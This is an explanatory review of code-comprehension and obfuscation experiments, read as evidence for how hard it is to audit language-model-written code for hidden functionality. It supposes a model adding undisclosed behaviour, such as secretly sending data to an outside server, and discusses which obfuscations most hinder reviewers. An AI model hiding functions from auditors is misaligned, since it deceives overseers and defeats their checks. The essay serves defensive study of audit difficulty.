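# Time, accuracy and confidence in reading obfuscated code as a measure of how hard AI-written code is to audit

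## What comprehension experiments measure and what a code audit requires

A code audit reviews a program to establish whether it does anything it should not. When a language model wrote the program, the reviewer typically has the source code and a statement of its purpose, and must decide whether it also does anything undisclosed. Hidden functionality is behaviour that falls outside a program's stated purpose and that the reviewer is not supposed to notice. For example, a tool that converts spreadsheets might also send a copy of each one to an outside server.

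The direct way to measure how hard that job is would be to plant hidden functions in some programs, leave others clean, hand both to reviewers and count what they catch. An older line of research offers a possible substitute. Specialists in software protection try to stop competitors and pirates from working out how a program works, and malware analysts try to work out what hostile programs do. Researchers in both fields have given people deliberately obscured code and recorded how long they took, how often they were right about what it does and, less often, how sure they felt. Those numbers can stand in for audit difficulty only if three claims hold:

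1. Some features of code make it harder for a person to understand.
2. That difficulty shows in the reader's time, accuracy and confidence.
3. The same difficulty makes hidden functions harder to find.

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) catalogued 95 studies from 1979 to 2019 in which people had to understand source code. In 67 of them, the main question was how something, such as variable naming or the reader's experience, affects comprehension. The other 28 looked for things that correlate with comprehension, such as brain activity. None examined how comprehension affects anything else, so these studies did not directly test whether understanding code helps people find hidden functions.

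The catalogue covers only bottom-up comprehension, in which a reader works from individual lines towards their purpose. In top-down comprehension, the reader starts with an expectation of what the program does and looks for code that fits it. An auditor who has read a model's description of its own code will probably do some of both, and if the description leaves out something the code does, it won't prompt a top-down reader to look for it.

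### One harmless function, obscured in three ways

Obfuscation makes code harder to understand without changing what it does. In *A Tutorial on Software Obfuscation*, Banescu and Pretschner describe an obfuscator as essentially a compiler that turns a program into an equivalent one that is harder to analyse. The C function below adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a limit.

```c
int sum_to(int limit) {
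    int i = 1, total = 0;
    while (i <= limit) {
        total += i;
        i++;
    }
    return total;
}
```

Identifier renaming replaces the names of variables and functions with meaningless or misleading ones.

```c
int f(int a) {
    int b = 1, c = 0;
    while (b <= a) {
        c += b;
        b++;
    }
    return c;
}
```

A misleading version would keep real words and attach them to the wrong things, for instance by calling the running total `largest`.

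Control-flow flattening cuts a program into blocks and has a central dispatcher run them, so the layout of the code no longer shows the order of execution. *Obfuscating C++ Programs via Control Flow Flattening* (László and Kiss, 2009) explains the method using nearly the same summing loop.

```c
int sum_to(int limit) {
    int i, total, state = 1;
    while (state != 0) {
        switch (state) {
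            case 1: i = 1; total = 0; state = 2; break;
            case 2: state = (i <= limit) ? 3 : 0; break;
            case 3: total += i; i++; state = 2; break;
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

The original loop is still there, but it now consists of blocks 2 and 3 passing control to each other. A reader discovers this only by following the value of `state`.

An opaque predicate is a condition that always has the same value but does not look as if it does. Obfuscators use it to add code that never runs.

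```c
    while (i <= limit) {
        if (i * (i + 1) % 2 == 0)
            total += i;
        else
            total -= limit;
        i++;
    }
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and the subtraction never runs. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) uses a closely related condition. In one variant, the branch that never runs contains a faulty copy of the real code, so that a reader who misjudges the condition misunderstands what the program does.

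All four versions return the same sum, but the formal definition of obfuscation in the 1997 report does not require full equivalence. It requires only the same observable behaviour, meaning behaviour as the user experiences it. The obfuscated program may create files or send messages over the Internet that the original did not, provided the user does not experience these side effects. This is harmless for a company guarding a trade secret, but an auditor is looking for exactly that kind of unnoticed message. Obscurity and hidden functionality can also occur separately. The summing function hides nothing in any of its versions, while a long program written in clear code can hide a function in one short line.

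### Potency, by formula and by experiment

Collberg and colleagues gave the name potency to the degree to which an obfuscation makes code harder for a person to understand, and they proposed a way to calculate it. Choose a complexity metric E, such as the length of the program, the depth of its nesting or its cyclomatic complexity, a count that rises with each decision point. Compute E for the original program P and for the obfuscated program P′. Then

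potency = E(P′) / E(P) − 1

and the obfuscation counts as potent if the result is above zero. László and Kiss flattened 23 functions from benchmark programs and found that cyclomatic complexity rose 3.95-fold on average, with a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 5. That is an average potency of 2.95, and no reader took part in establishing it.

The formula gives a score of zero to renaming, such as swapping `total` for `c`, because none of the metrics that Collberg and colleagues list depends on the names in a program. Yet they rate scrambled names as much more potent than lost formatting, because names carry so much information for the reader. They also concede that the formula can score a change too highly. Adding a test such as `if (5==2)` raises the score, although simple tools can remove it at once. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, adds that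 researchers dispute the validity of such metrics even for ordinary software, and that the definition leaves open which part of a program to measure. Experiments with students have examined whether the scores predict how well people do.

The other way to estimate potency is to run experiments with people, which few researchers do. In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation and its analysis and found 20 (3.5%) that report such experiments. Professional protection experts took part in only three experiments, and only five papers describe sessions that lasted a working day or more. In six of the 21 entries in their table, the subjects worked from source code, as the auditor of a model's output would; in the rest, they worked from compiled or intermediate code. De Sutter and colleagues treat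 it as an open question whether short sessions with non-experts and toy programs are much of a guide to real attacks, and the same doubt applies to audits.

### What readers do and what experimenters record

Experimenters cannot observe understanding directly, so they infer it from how readers perform on a task. In a functionality question, readers say what a piece of code does or what some part of it is for. In output prediction, they say what the program will print or return for a given input. In a repair task, they find or fix a fault. In the catalogue by Wyrich and colleagues, where one study could use several tasks, 33 studies used comprehension questions, 26 had readers give a program's output and 22 had them give a summary. Seven had readers find a bug and three had them fix one. Only one had them judge whether the code was correct, which is the closest of these tasks to an auditor's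 verdict.

The tasks require different kinds of understanding. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, points out that a reader can predict an output by executing the code one instruction at a time, without grasping what it is for. Explaining a function's purpose or limitations requires understanding the code as a whole. A reader can find some technical errors by skimming, but finding a call to the wrong helper function takes more understanding. Output prediction is also a weak stand-in for auditing because the reader follows only the path that one input takes, and a hidden function may sit on a path that ordinary inputs never reach.

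These tasks produce three measures. Comprehension accuracy is the share of questions or tasks that a reader gets right, and 70 of the 95 studies measured correctness in some form. Time to answer is how long the reader takes to finish, usually under a time limit. Self-rated confidence is how sure readers say they are of an answer, and four of the 95 studies asked for it.

Feitelson advises against merging time and accuracy into a single score, such as correct answers per minute, when the code may mislead readers. In an experiment Feitelson cites, loops that counted down took readers a little longer than ordinary ones, while loops with an unusual starting or stopping point caused more errors. The suggested interpretation is that readers take longer when code is difficult and make more errors the further it departs from what they expect. If so, a hidden function that looks routine would cause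 errors without slowing readers down, and long reading times would be a poor warning of it.

Time limits also make difficulty harder to measure. Suppose ten people have thirty minutes each and four run out. Those four times are censored, meaning we know only that each person would have needed more than thirty minutes. Averaging only the six who finished makes the code look easier than it was, and counting the other four as exactly thirty minutes still understates the difficulty. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, was designed for such data. Feitelson mentions extending it to wrong answers, on the reasoning that someone who answered wrongly after twelve minutes would have needed more than twelve to answer correctly. This extension suits a puzzle better than an audit, because a reviewer who wrongly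 approves a program stops looking and may never find the right answer.

Confidence is calibrated if answers held with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration differs from accuracy, since someone who gets half the answers right and claims 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. To test calibration, an experimenter must ask for confidence as a probability. A five-point scale from "unsure" to "sure" allows only a weaker test, whether surer answers are more often right. Feitelson describes work by Simone Scalabrino and colleagues that distinguishes perceived understanding (readers say they understood) from actual understanding (they answer questions correctly) and uses the gap to score how deceptive a piece of code is. The gap matters a good deal in an audit because a wrongly confident reviewer signs off on code when an unsure one could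 ask for help.

### Finding something that may not be there

A question about what a given piece of code does tells the reader where to look, but an auditor has to find the relevant code first. Banescu and Pretschner sort analysts' aims into understanding code, recovering a piece of data and locating a function. An earlier scheme had placed the question of whether a program is malicious partly under locating, but Banescu and Pretschner move it to understanding because answering it requires some understanding of the code. An audit plausibly requires both locating and understanding. De Sutter observes that obfuscation can work by preventing analysts from narrowing their search, rather than by making the crucial fragment hard to understand once they have it. An experiment that gives readers the fragment does not measure that effect.

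There is another difference. A pirate who attacks a licence check knows that the program contains one, whereas the auditor's program may be clean. Performance then depends on two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty code that reviewers flag, and a miss is faulty code that they pass. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound code that they flag. A reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate and is useless. To separate the ability to tell faulty code from sound code from mere readiness to raise the alarm, psychologists use the sensitivity index

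d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is zero. Reviewers who flag sound code as often as faulty code have a d′ of zero, however suspicious or trusting they are, and d′ grows as the hit rate rises above the false-alarm rate. The usual interpretation of d′ assumes that reviewers' suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for sound and faulty code. Also, d′ has no finite value when either rate is 0% or 100%, which happens easily in small samples.

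Calculating d′ requires a false-alarm rate, so an experiment must include sound code and let readers flag it as flawed. Questions about what a function does don't provide that rate, however hard they are.

### How task, code and participants shape a result

Even when an experiment measures only comprehension, its design can determine the result. Feitelson gives the example of a 1983 study, which found that indentation had some effect when readers answered questions that depended partly on the block structure of a 102-line Pascal program. A replication decades later found no effect when readers predicted the output of single 17-line functions. Only the older task gave readers much reason to use the indentation.

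Many readers also take shortcuts, understanding only as much of a program as they need to answer a specific question. They can therefore answer questions about one part accurately without ever looking at the rest, which could well contain a hidden function.

The choice of code matters as much. In an experiment that Feitelson ran with Eran Avidan, readers saw six real library functions with either their original names or single letters such as a, b and c. For three of the functions, the time to understand them did not differ significantly between versions. Several readers made mistakes, all of them on the versions with the original names, so names that developers had chosen in good faith were worse than meaningless letters. An experiment that uses ordinary code as its easy baseline may therefore be comparing one confusing version with another.

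Readers can also sometimes spot a planted fault without understanding the program. Feitelson criticises a study in which readers had to notice that a program called a helper function for lower-casing letters instead of the one for capitalising them. The lower-casing function was there only to create the fault, and nothing in the faulty version called the capitalising function. Either clue could have alerted a reader. Hidden functions planted to test auditors could leave similar clues, which would make the hit rates too high.

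The median study in the Wyrich catalogue had 34 participants. About 54% of the studies used only students, and fewer than 10% used only professionals. Feitelson thinks the contrast between students and professionals is too crude, because what matters is having the skill and the kind of knowledge the task requires. He distinguishes technical knowledge, of the language and its tools, from domain knowledge, of what the application is supposed to do and why. A reviewer can find a null pointer with technical knowledge alone, but has to know something about payroll to see that a payroll program has no reason to contact a particular server. Ten of the 95 studies deliberately chose code that readers could understand without domain knowledge.

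## Malware analysts answering questions about decompiled code

Malware usually reaches an analyst as a compiled program, without its source code. Compilation strips out variable names, data types and much of the visible structure, because the processor does not need them. A decompiler works backwards from the compiled program to readable source code, called decompiled code. In *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware*, Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues (2016) took six malicious functions, ran each through three decompilers and asked people what the code did.

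A function does the same thing whichever decompiler an analyst uses, but some decompilers produce much more readable code. The study is therefore close to an obfuscation experiment in reverse, and it can show whether people are slower, less accurate and less confident when code is harder to read.

### Six functions and three decompilers

Yakdan (2018), in *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation*, gives the full design. Hex-Rays, the industry-standard decompiler, produces code with many redundant variables and `goto` statements, which jump to a labelled line elsewhere. Yakdan's own decompiler, DREAM, produces no `goto` statements. An extended version, DREAM++, also simplifies expressions and loops, names some variables after how the code uses them, and recognises certain standard routines. For example, where Hex-Rays shows a loop that counts the characters in a string, DREAM++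 shows a call to `strlen`, the standard C function that does this.

The researchers asked three outside malware analysts for code they had needed to analyse at work, to avoid choosing functions that would favour DREAM++. Each function had to make sense without the rest of the malware. Two of the final six came from the Stuxnet worm. One decrypts the worm's main component and the other decodes hidden text. A function from Cridex looks up the address of a Windows function by name, so that the malware doesn't have to list the functions it uses. One from URLZone extracts a marked word from a string, one from Andromeda downloads and runs a program, and one from Simda generates the web addresses the malware uses to contact its operators.

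Twenty-one students and nine professional malware analysts completed the study. The students had taken a lab course in malware analysis and had a median of one year's experience. The researchers had invited 31 professionals, so the nine who finished may be unusually keen. Everyone worked online and could search the web and edit the code, for instance to rename variables.

Because skill varies so much between people, each participant used all three decompilers, each on one medium and one hard function. Practice and tiredness could still favour a decompiler because of its place in the order, so Yakdan rotated the order of the decompilers (six possibilities) and the order of the two difficulty levels (two possibilities). The 12 resulting sequences could not be filled evenly because neither group's size was a multiple of 12.

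The researchers weighted each question by its importance for understanding the function. They counted a score above 70% as a pass, judging that such answers would be useful to a malware analysis team. They could not mark blind, because the answers mentioned variable names and loops that showed which decompiler's output the participant had read. They therefore knew which answers came from people using DREAM++, their own decompiler.

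### What the downloader questions test

The Andromeda function works as follows, in simplified form:

```text
repeat up to 5 times, 3 seconds apart:
    code = 64
    try to download a file
    no Internet connection?        return code
    download failed?               try again
    if the file is a Zip archive:
        code = 66; unpack it       (if that fails, try again)
        code = 67; check contents  (if not a program, try again)
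    otherwise, if it is not a program:
        code = 65; try again
    save the program               (if that fails, return 69)
    start the program              (if that fails, return 70)
    return 0
return code
```

Participants answered five questions about the function. The first was about its purpose, and answering it required connecting the download, the checks, the saved file and the new process. Participants had a good deal of help with this question. The researchers explained the two other functions that the function calls, `requestUpdate` and `unzipDownload`, and said that the first tries to download a file from the Internet. The Windows functions for writing a file and starting a process also appeared under their real names.

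The question about how many download attempts are possible tests whether a reader can trace a counter. The correct answer is five. The counter starts at five, but the first download happens before the loop and the counter drops before each retry, so a reader could easily answer four or six. In the Hex-Rays version, a failure in the unpacking code sends the program back into a loop it has already left, which confused a student in the pilot study.

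One question asked what kinds of file the function downloads. Answering it from the Hex-Rays or DREAM version takes technical knowledge, because the reader has to know that Windows programs begin with the letters MZ and Zip archives with PK. Hex-Rays prints each pair of letters backwards and DREAM prints it as a number, while DREAM++ shows a constant with "EXE" or "ZIP" in its name. Another question asked when the function creates a file on disk. To answer it, a reader has to work backwards from the line that creates the file to the conditions for reaching it. The function creates the file only if the download is a program, either as it arrives or after unpacking.

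The last question, which outcome leads to which return code, requires the most complete reading because every path through the function ends in a code. Readers can easily miss that the function resets the code to 64 before each retry, so four unusable files followed by a lost connection produce the same code as having no connection. Of the five questions, this one comes closest to an audit because understanding the main path is not enough, though it still tells readers what to list.

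### How often readers understood the code

The table gives the results by group, along with the share of favourable answers to the rating questions that participants answered after each task.

| Readers and decompiler | Tasks passed | Average score | Favourable on usability | Favourable on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Hex-Rays | 11 of 42 | 38% | 17% | 45% |
| Students, DREAM | 16 of 42 | 51% | 29% | 59% |
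| Students, DREAM++ | 30 of 42 | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| Professionals, Hex-Rays | 9 of 18 | 61% | 27% | 38% |
| Professionals, DREAM | 15 of 18 | 79% | 42% | 45% |
| Professionals, DREAM++ | 15 of 18 | 85% | 57% | 63% |

Students were much more accurate when the code was more readable. They passed nearly three times as many tasks with DREAM++ as with Hex-Rays, and DREAM++'s lead over each of the other two decompilers was statistically significant. Professionals also did better with DREAM++, passing 15 tasks compared with 9 for Hex-Rays, but there were only nine of them, so the difference could be chance. They did much better with Hex-Rays than the students did, and Yakdan suggests this is because they are used to it. They still failed half of their Hex-Rays tasks, even though it is the industry's standard tool and each task covered a single function that someone else had already picked out.

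Results for individual functions come from only six to eight students per decompiler, so they are only suggestive. The times below cover only the students who passed.

| Function | Lines in Hex-Rays | Hex-Rays | DREAM | DREAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption (Stuxnet) | 39 | 2 of 7, 57 min | 4 of 7, 29 min | 3 of 7, 8 min |
| Text decoding (Stuxnet) | 28 | 1 of 7, 19 min | 3 of 6, 30 min | 6 of 8, 30 min |
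| Function lookup (Cridex) | 98 | 1 of 7, 27 min | 1 of 8, 32 min | 5 of 6, 14 min |
| String parsing (URLZone) | 54 | 2 of 7, 50 min | 2 of 7, 23 min | 5 of 7, 31 min |
| Downloader (Andromeda) | 81 | 4 of 7, 37 min | 5 of 6, 27 min | 7 of 8, 23 min |
| Address generator (Simda) | 148 | 1 of 7, 44 min | 1 of 8, 54 min | 4 of 6, 29 min |

With Hex-Rays, students understood the downloader best, probably because so many informative names survived in it. The Cridex function shows the value of names more clearly. One question asked Hex-Rays and DREAM readers to explain a loop that measures the length of a string. DREAM++ readers got the same question about a line that calls `strlen`, so they could answer it by knowing or looking up that one name. This helps an analyst, provided the name is right.

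Students did not always work out what a function did, even when the decompiled code was clear. DREAM++ reduced the Stuxnet decryption function to 12 lines, but only three of seven students passed with it, compared with four of seven who used DREAM's longer version. The three who passed with DREAM++ took about 8 minutes. Every line of the function is simple arithmetic on bytes, and a reader can follow all of it without realising that it decrypts data.

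### Where the 39 minutes come from

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, cite Yakdan's study as evidence that people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common malware-analysis questions about decompiled snippets of less than 150 lines. The study does not report that average, but its six student times for Hex-Rays have a mean of 39.1 minutes, which is very likely the source.

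If so, the figure covers only students reading output from Hex-Rays, one of the three decompilers. The same calculation gives about 32 minutes for DREAM and 22 for DREAM++. It also gives each function equal weight, although three of the six Hex-Rays times come from a single student each. (Yakdan labels the times as medians in one place and averages in another, but the two are the same when there are only one or two times.) The longest Hex-Rays listing has 148 lines and the average is about 75, so using the figure to estimate reading times for large programs would mean extrapolating far beyond the code tested.

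The biggest problem is that the 39-minute average covers only the 11 of 42 student attempts that passed. Many of the others gave up or answered wrongly, and their times are missing. This can be misleading. Only one of the seven students using Hex-Rays solved the text-decoding function, but that student took 19 minutes, which makes Hex-Rays look better for this function than the other two decompilers, at 30 minutes. Yakdan therefore ran no statistical test on the times and described only a trend towards faster solutions with DREAM++. With Hex-Rays, students would probably need well over 39 minutes on average to reach a correct answer. The average may be lower for professionals, but the published times do not include them.

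### Whether ratings tracked performance

After each task, participants rated their agreement with eight statements. Six concerned usability, such as whether the code was easy to read, and two concerned trust in the decompiler. Half the statements were negative, to offset any habit of agreeing with everything. At the end, participants saw all three versions of each function side by side, under neutral labels, and rated each decompiler from 1 to 10.

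The students' ratings and scores put the decompilers in the same order. The professionals clearly preferred DREAM++ to DREAM, although they passed exactly as many tasks with each and their average scores did not differ significantly. DREAM++ may have saved them effort that the scores do not measure, but a preference for one version of some code is weak evidence that the reader understands it better. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues later found a similar preference for names that a machine-learning tool had added, without a measurable gain in understanding.

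One of the usability statements measured confidence: "I am sure that I correctly understood what this code does." Students and professionals together agreed with it 30% of the time for Hex-Rays, where they passed 33% of the tasks, 40% for DREAM, where they passed 52%, and 47% for DREAM++, where they passed 75%. Confidence rose with performance, though by less, and there is no sign of general overconfidence. Readers did not give probabilities, so this is not a test of calibration, and the totals cannot be used to tell whether the people who felt sure were the ones who were right.

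Decompilers make mistakes, so readers' trust in their output is a separate question. Readers agreed that the code was correct 58% of the time for DREAM++ and 33% for Hex-Rays. Yet Hex-Rays was more accurate on the text-decoding function. The DREAM++ version adds 2 to a pointer to two-byte values, which in C moves it forward four bytes, so the code as written skips every second character. Participants had to decode a sample that spells "info", and anyone who applied the rules of C strictly to the DREAM++ version would have recovered only the "i" and the "f". Some of the trust in DREAM++ seems to have come from its readability rather than its correctness.

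### What analysts do before they have a function to read

Participants were told in the invitation that each task would be one function from a malware sample, so they never had to decide whether a program was malicious or which part of it to read. Many of the questions also pointed to particular lines. The set contained no harmless functions, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate.

For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professional malware analysts from 18 companies. The most common main goal, shared by eight of them, was to identify a sample's malicious behaviour, such as the files it changes and the servers it contacts. Seven tracked attackers' tactics across many samples. Others sorted malware into families, wrote reports for clients or collected addresses to block. Most handled between 5 and 20 samples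 a week, so they could not read everything closely, and they commonly gave low priority to variants of malware they already knew.

Reading code was only part of the analysts' job. All five common workflows that Yong Wong and colleagues identified included a step for running the sample in a controlled environment and watching what it did. Many analysts read the code closely only when this failed, for example because the malware detected the test environment and stayed inactive. The experiment by Yakdan and colleagues thus resembles a late and difficult stage of the work.

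Running a program does not settle what counts as malicious, though. One analyst warned that a record of a program's activity mixes suspicious events with the normal behaviour of Windows and other software, and that this often misleads people. An auditor has the same problem with a program that may be entirely harmless, and the questions about decompiled functions do not address it.

Finding the right code takes skill too. Votipka and colleagues watched 16 reverse engineers, people who work out how compiled programs function, re-enact a recent job. The engineers began with an overview of the program, used it to choose which functions to examine, and then tested specific hypotheses by running the code or reading it closely. The original jobs had taken from several hours to several weeks. Yakdan's participants skipped the overview and most of the work of choosing functions.

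In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues directly measured which parts of the code 33 experts and 39 novices chose to read as they worked out what would make two small programs print a success message. Participants read the programs in assembly language, a text form of machine code. The programs consisted of 155 basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. The screen blurred every block except the one under the mouse, so the researchers could time each look.

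About 60% of the blocks mattered for the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 of the 155 blocks, while the median novice skipped only 6. On average, experts dismissed 22% of the blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, against 7% for novices. A block's length correlated only weakly with the time people spent on it. That fits the student results, where one of the shortest functions had the slowest Hex-Rays time.

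Experts finished in 92 minutes on average and novices in 340, but this comparison is partly circular because Mantovani and colleagues counted anyone who took more than 172 minutes as a novice. The finding about skipped code is more useful here. Experts could safely ignore a block because they knew what they were looking for and could tell that the block did not lead there. An auditor who does not know what the hidden function does, or whether there is one, cannot rule out code this way. The first program contained two error-handling functions as decoys, to see whether people would recognise and ignore them. Ignoring them was correct in this exercise, but an auditor who did the same could miss a function hidden in an error handler. The recordings cannot show how often skipping leads to a miss, because the analysis covers only people who solved both exercises.

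## Students modifying obfuscated programs

The researchers who tested malware analysts made hard code easier to read, whereas specialists in software protection start with a readable program and obfuscate it. These specialists then ask people, usually students, to change what the program does. Success is easy to judge because the altered program either behaves as required or doesn't.

### A racing game and a chat program

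*A Family of Experiments to Assess the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Source Code Obfuscation* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with 74 students at four universities. The students worked on two Java programs of just over 1,000 lines each, a two-player car-racing game and a chat program. Part of each program runs on the user's computer, so a dishonest user can decompile that part and alter it to cheat. The students played the dishonest user. They had the decompiled code, a short description of the program and a standard development environment with a debugger, and they could run the program as often as they liked.

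Each program came with two comprehension tasks and two change tasks. For the comprehension tasks in the racing game, students had to find the width in pixels of the entrance to the refuelling box, and then point out the lines that add a lap when a car crosses the start line. For the change tasks, they had to let the car take a shortcut through the middle of the track and stop the fuel from running down. The chat tasks were similar, and one change was to send every message to a room that the user had not joined. One of the researchers marked the comprehension answers, and automated tests decided whether a change worked. The tests covered only the requested behaviour, so a student could pass after breaking something else.

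Every student worked on both programs, in two sessions of two hours each, with a different version of the code each time. Three experiments compared clear code with obfuscated code, and two compared identifier renaming with opaque predicates. The table shows how many tasks students got right and the average time for correct answers.

| Experiment and task | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
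| I (10 Master's students), comprehension | Clear: 11 of 18, 7.4 min | Renamed: 8 of 20, 19.0 min |
| I, change | Clear: 15 of 18, 11.4 min | Renamed: 8 of 20, 14.8 min |
| II (22 PhD students), comprehension | Clear: 23 of 38, 4.8 min | Renamed: 27 of 44, 12.5 min |
| II, change | Clear: 33 of 38, 4.5 min | Renamed: 24 of 40, 9.9 min |
| III (16 Master's students), comprehension | Clear: 20 of 32, 4.2 min | Opaque predicates: 19 of 28, 5.2 min |
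| III, change | Clear: 21 of 32, 5.6 min | Opaque predicates: 22 of 28, 8.6 min |
| IV (13 Master's students), comprehension | Renamed: 8 of 22, 19.3 min | Opaque predicates: 13 of 25, 17.8 min |
| IV, change | Renamed: 6 of 8, 11.5 min | Opaque predicates: 9 of 12, 11.3 min |
| V (13 Bachelor's students), comprehension | Renamed: 12 of 24, 32.9 min | Opaque predicates: 12 of 24, 17.9 min |
| V, change | Renamed: 0 of 17 | Opaque predicates: 2 of 21 |

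The earlier *Towards Experimental Evaluation of Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2008) reports exactly the same counts as experiment I, so it is not separate evidence. It gives the number of students as eight, which must be a mistake, because eight students doing two comprehension tasks each on renamed code could not have handed in 20.

### Why renaming did more harm than opaque predicates

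Students took more than twice as long to complete comprehension tasks correctly with renamed code as with clear code. Their accuracy on the comprehension tasks did not fall significantly, and in experiment II it was about 61% for both versions. But in experiments I and II together, they completed 48 of 56 changes on clear code (86%) and 32 of 60 on renamed code (53%).

The order of the tasks may explain part of this. Students did the comprehension tasks first, so anyone who spent longer on them had less time left for the changes. The same difficulty could then appear as extra time on comprehension and as failure on the changes. Ceccato and colleagues also calculated correct answers per minute, which fell from 0.15 to 0.06 for comprehension in experiment II, but that figure alone doesn't show that accuracy had not changed.

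Opaque predicates had much less effect than renaming. In experiment III, students were right slightly more often with them, though the difference could easily be chance. Only the time for the change tasks rose significantly. It is harder to draw conclusions from the direct comparisons between the two techniques. The 13 students in experiment IV could have submitted up to 26 changes for each version, but the results cover only 8 and 12, and the students who completed them were probably the stronger ones. The Bachelor's students in experiment V completed only 2 of 38 changes, too few to compare, but they took far longer to understand renamed code (33 minutes) than code with opaque predicates (18 minutes).

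Ceccato and colleagues were surprised that renaming, the simpler technique, worked better than opaque predicates. Their explanation is that renaming makes it hard to find the right part of the program. In a questionnaire afterwards, students reported struggling to locate features in renamed code, but few had trouble understanding or changing a feature once they had found it. They had no particular trouble locating features in code with opaque predicates. They could also run the program, see which branches executed and ignore the others.

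A reviewer can't safely narrow the search in an audit in either of these ways. They have no name to search for, and a branch that never runs during testing may be a hidden function that runs only when triggered.

The weak result for opaque predicates may also depend on how the researchers made them. Decompilers failed on the output of the available tools, so Ceccato and colleagues used their own program to insert the predicates into the source code. They warn that the technique's strength varies with the complexity of the conditions and with the code in the branches that never run.

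Software companies worry most about the fastest attacker, since one person who breaks the protection can share the method with everyone else. Ceccato and colleagues therefore also compared the shortest times. In experiment I, the quickest correct answer to the first chat question took 1 minute on clear code and 25 minutes on renamed code. In experiment II, which had more students and more experienced ones, the quickest times were 1 minute and 5 minutes, respectively. Each figure comes from only one person, but the same reasoning applies to auditing. If several reviewers check the same program independently, only one needs to find the hidden function, provided that the others believe the warning.

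### What programming experience is worth

More experienced students did better in these five experiments. Ceccato and colleagues found no significant interaction between experience and obfuscation, meaning no sign that obfuscation affected experienced students more or less than others, but their design was very unlikely to detect one. All the PhD students took part in a single experiment, on renaming, and all the Bachelor's students in another that included no clear code. How much obfuscation hinders a beginner therefore cannot be estimated from these data.

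*Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently* (Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues, 2018) repeated part of the work with 66 university students. It confirmed that two obfuscation methods made programs harder to understand, and it did find an interaction between experience and obfuscation. Experienced programmers generally understood more than inexperienced ones, but their advantage was much smaller when the code was obfuscated.

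What the experienced group's smaller lead on obfuscated code implies about skill depends on how one measures the lead. If obfuscation halved everybody's performance, the gap between the two groups would halve too, but the experienced group would still be just as far ahead in proportion. A stronger reading is that experience consists partly of recognising familiar names and structures, which obfuscation removes. This reading fits a result from Ceccato and colleagues, in which students worked more efficiently on the comprehension tasks in their second session but improved much more on clear code than on obfuscated code. For audits, either reading is a reason not to assume that a senior reviewer will make up for obscure code.

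Hänsch and colleagues also found that some techniques significantly impeded comprehension even though tools existed to undo them. This supports an old distinction between potency, which is how much an obfuscation confuses a human reader, and resilience, which is how well it withstands automatic removal. It also suggests that having a tool doesn't guarantee benefiting from it. The development environment in the earlier experiments could rename a variable throughout the program, so students could replace a meaningless name once they had worked out what it stood for, but Ceccato and colleagues observed that inexperienced students preferred to leave the code as it was.

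### Three C programs with a visible bug

A larger experiment, which Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) describe in *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs Protected with Obfuscation*, involved 152 Master's students at the Politecnico di Torino. The researchers planted one bug in each of three small C programs and asked students to find and fix it. The programs were an arithmetic quiz, a converter from numerals to English words, and a game of tic-tac-toe against the computer.

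Each bug was obvious to anyone who ran the program and took only a small edit to fix. The quiz rejected correct answers because it scrambled the right result before comparing it with the user's answer. The converter looked up the wrong entry in a table, so 2 came out as "three". In tic-tac-toe, the function that checks for a winner altered the board whenever the user won, so the computer won instead. It contained `return matrix[i][0]='O'` instead of `return matrix[i][0]`.

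The tic-tac-toe bug is quite similar to hidden functionality because it is a small, deliberate addition that favors the program over the user, and the program's description does not mention it. However, the students knew that something was wrong and could watch it happen.

Regano and colleagues obfuscated the programs with Tigress, a free tool for C, using two variants of control-flow flattening. One cut the program into smaller blocks, which gave the dispatcher more cases to handle. The other used opaque predicates to disguise how the program chooses the next block. A third, layered version combined the two. All three versions also replaced text such as "Wrong!" with calls to functions that produce it while the program runs, so students could not find the bug by searching for the message on their screen.

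Each student began with a 40-minute warm-up on an unobfuscated version of one program. They then did two 70-minute main tasks on the other two programs, one obfuscated with a single variant of flattening and the other with the layered version. Some students got the layered version first. The statistical tests exclude the warm-up, so the experiment measures the effect of adding layers to a single technique, but not the effect of obfuscation compared with clear code.

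Students reported how long they took, which the researchers checked against the submission times, and whether they had succeeded. The researchers compiled the repaired programs and ran them against test cases. They manually checked every disagreement between a student's verdict and the tests, but they do not report how many students wrongly believed they had fixed the bug, which would have been one of the study's most useful numbers for understanding audits. Students could also run their repaired program to see whether the symptom had gone, whereas reviewers who approve a program with a hidden function in it get no such signal.

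### How often students fixed the bug

The two rates in the fourth column belong to the two variants of flattening on their own.

| Program | Lines before obfuscation | Lines with one variant | Success with one variant | Lines when layered | Success when layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic quiz | 219 | 361 to 426 | 64% and 76% | 1,024 | 33% |
| Number converter | 274 | 349 to 373 | 64% and 81% | 629 | 62% |
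| Tic-tac-toe | 162 | 255 to 259 | 69% and 88% | 586 | 52% |

Layering reduced the share of bugs students fixed most in the quiz and made little difference in the converter. Judging from the percentages, students fixed 112 of 152 bugs (74%) across all three programs with a single variant and 74 of 152 (49%) with the layered version.

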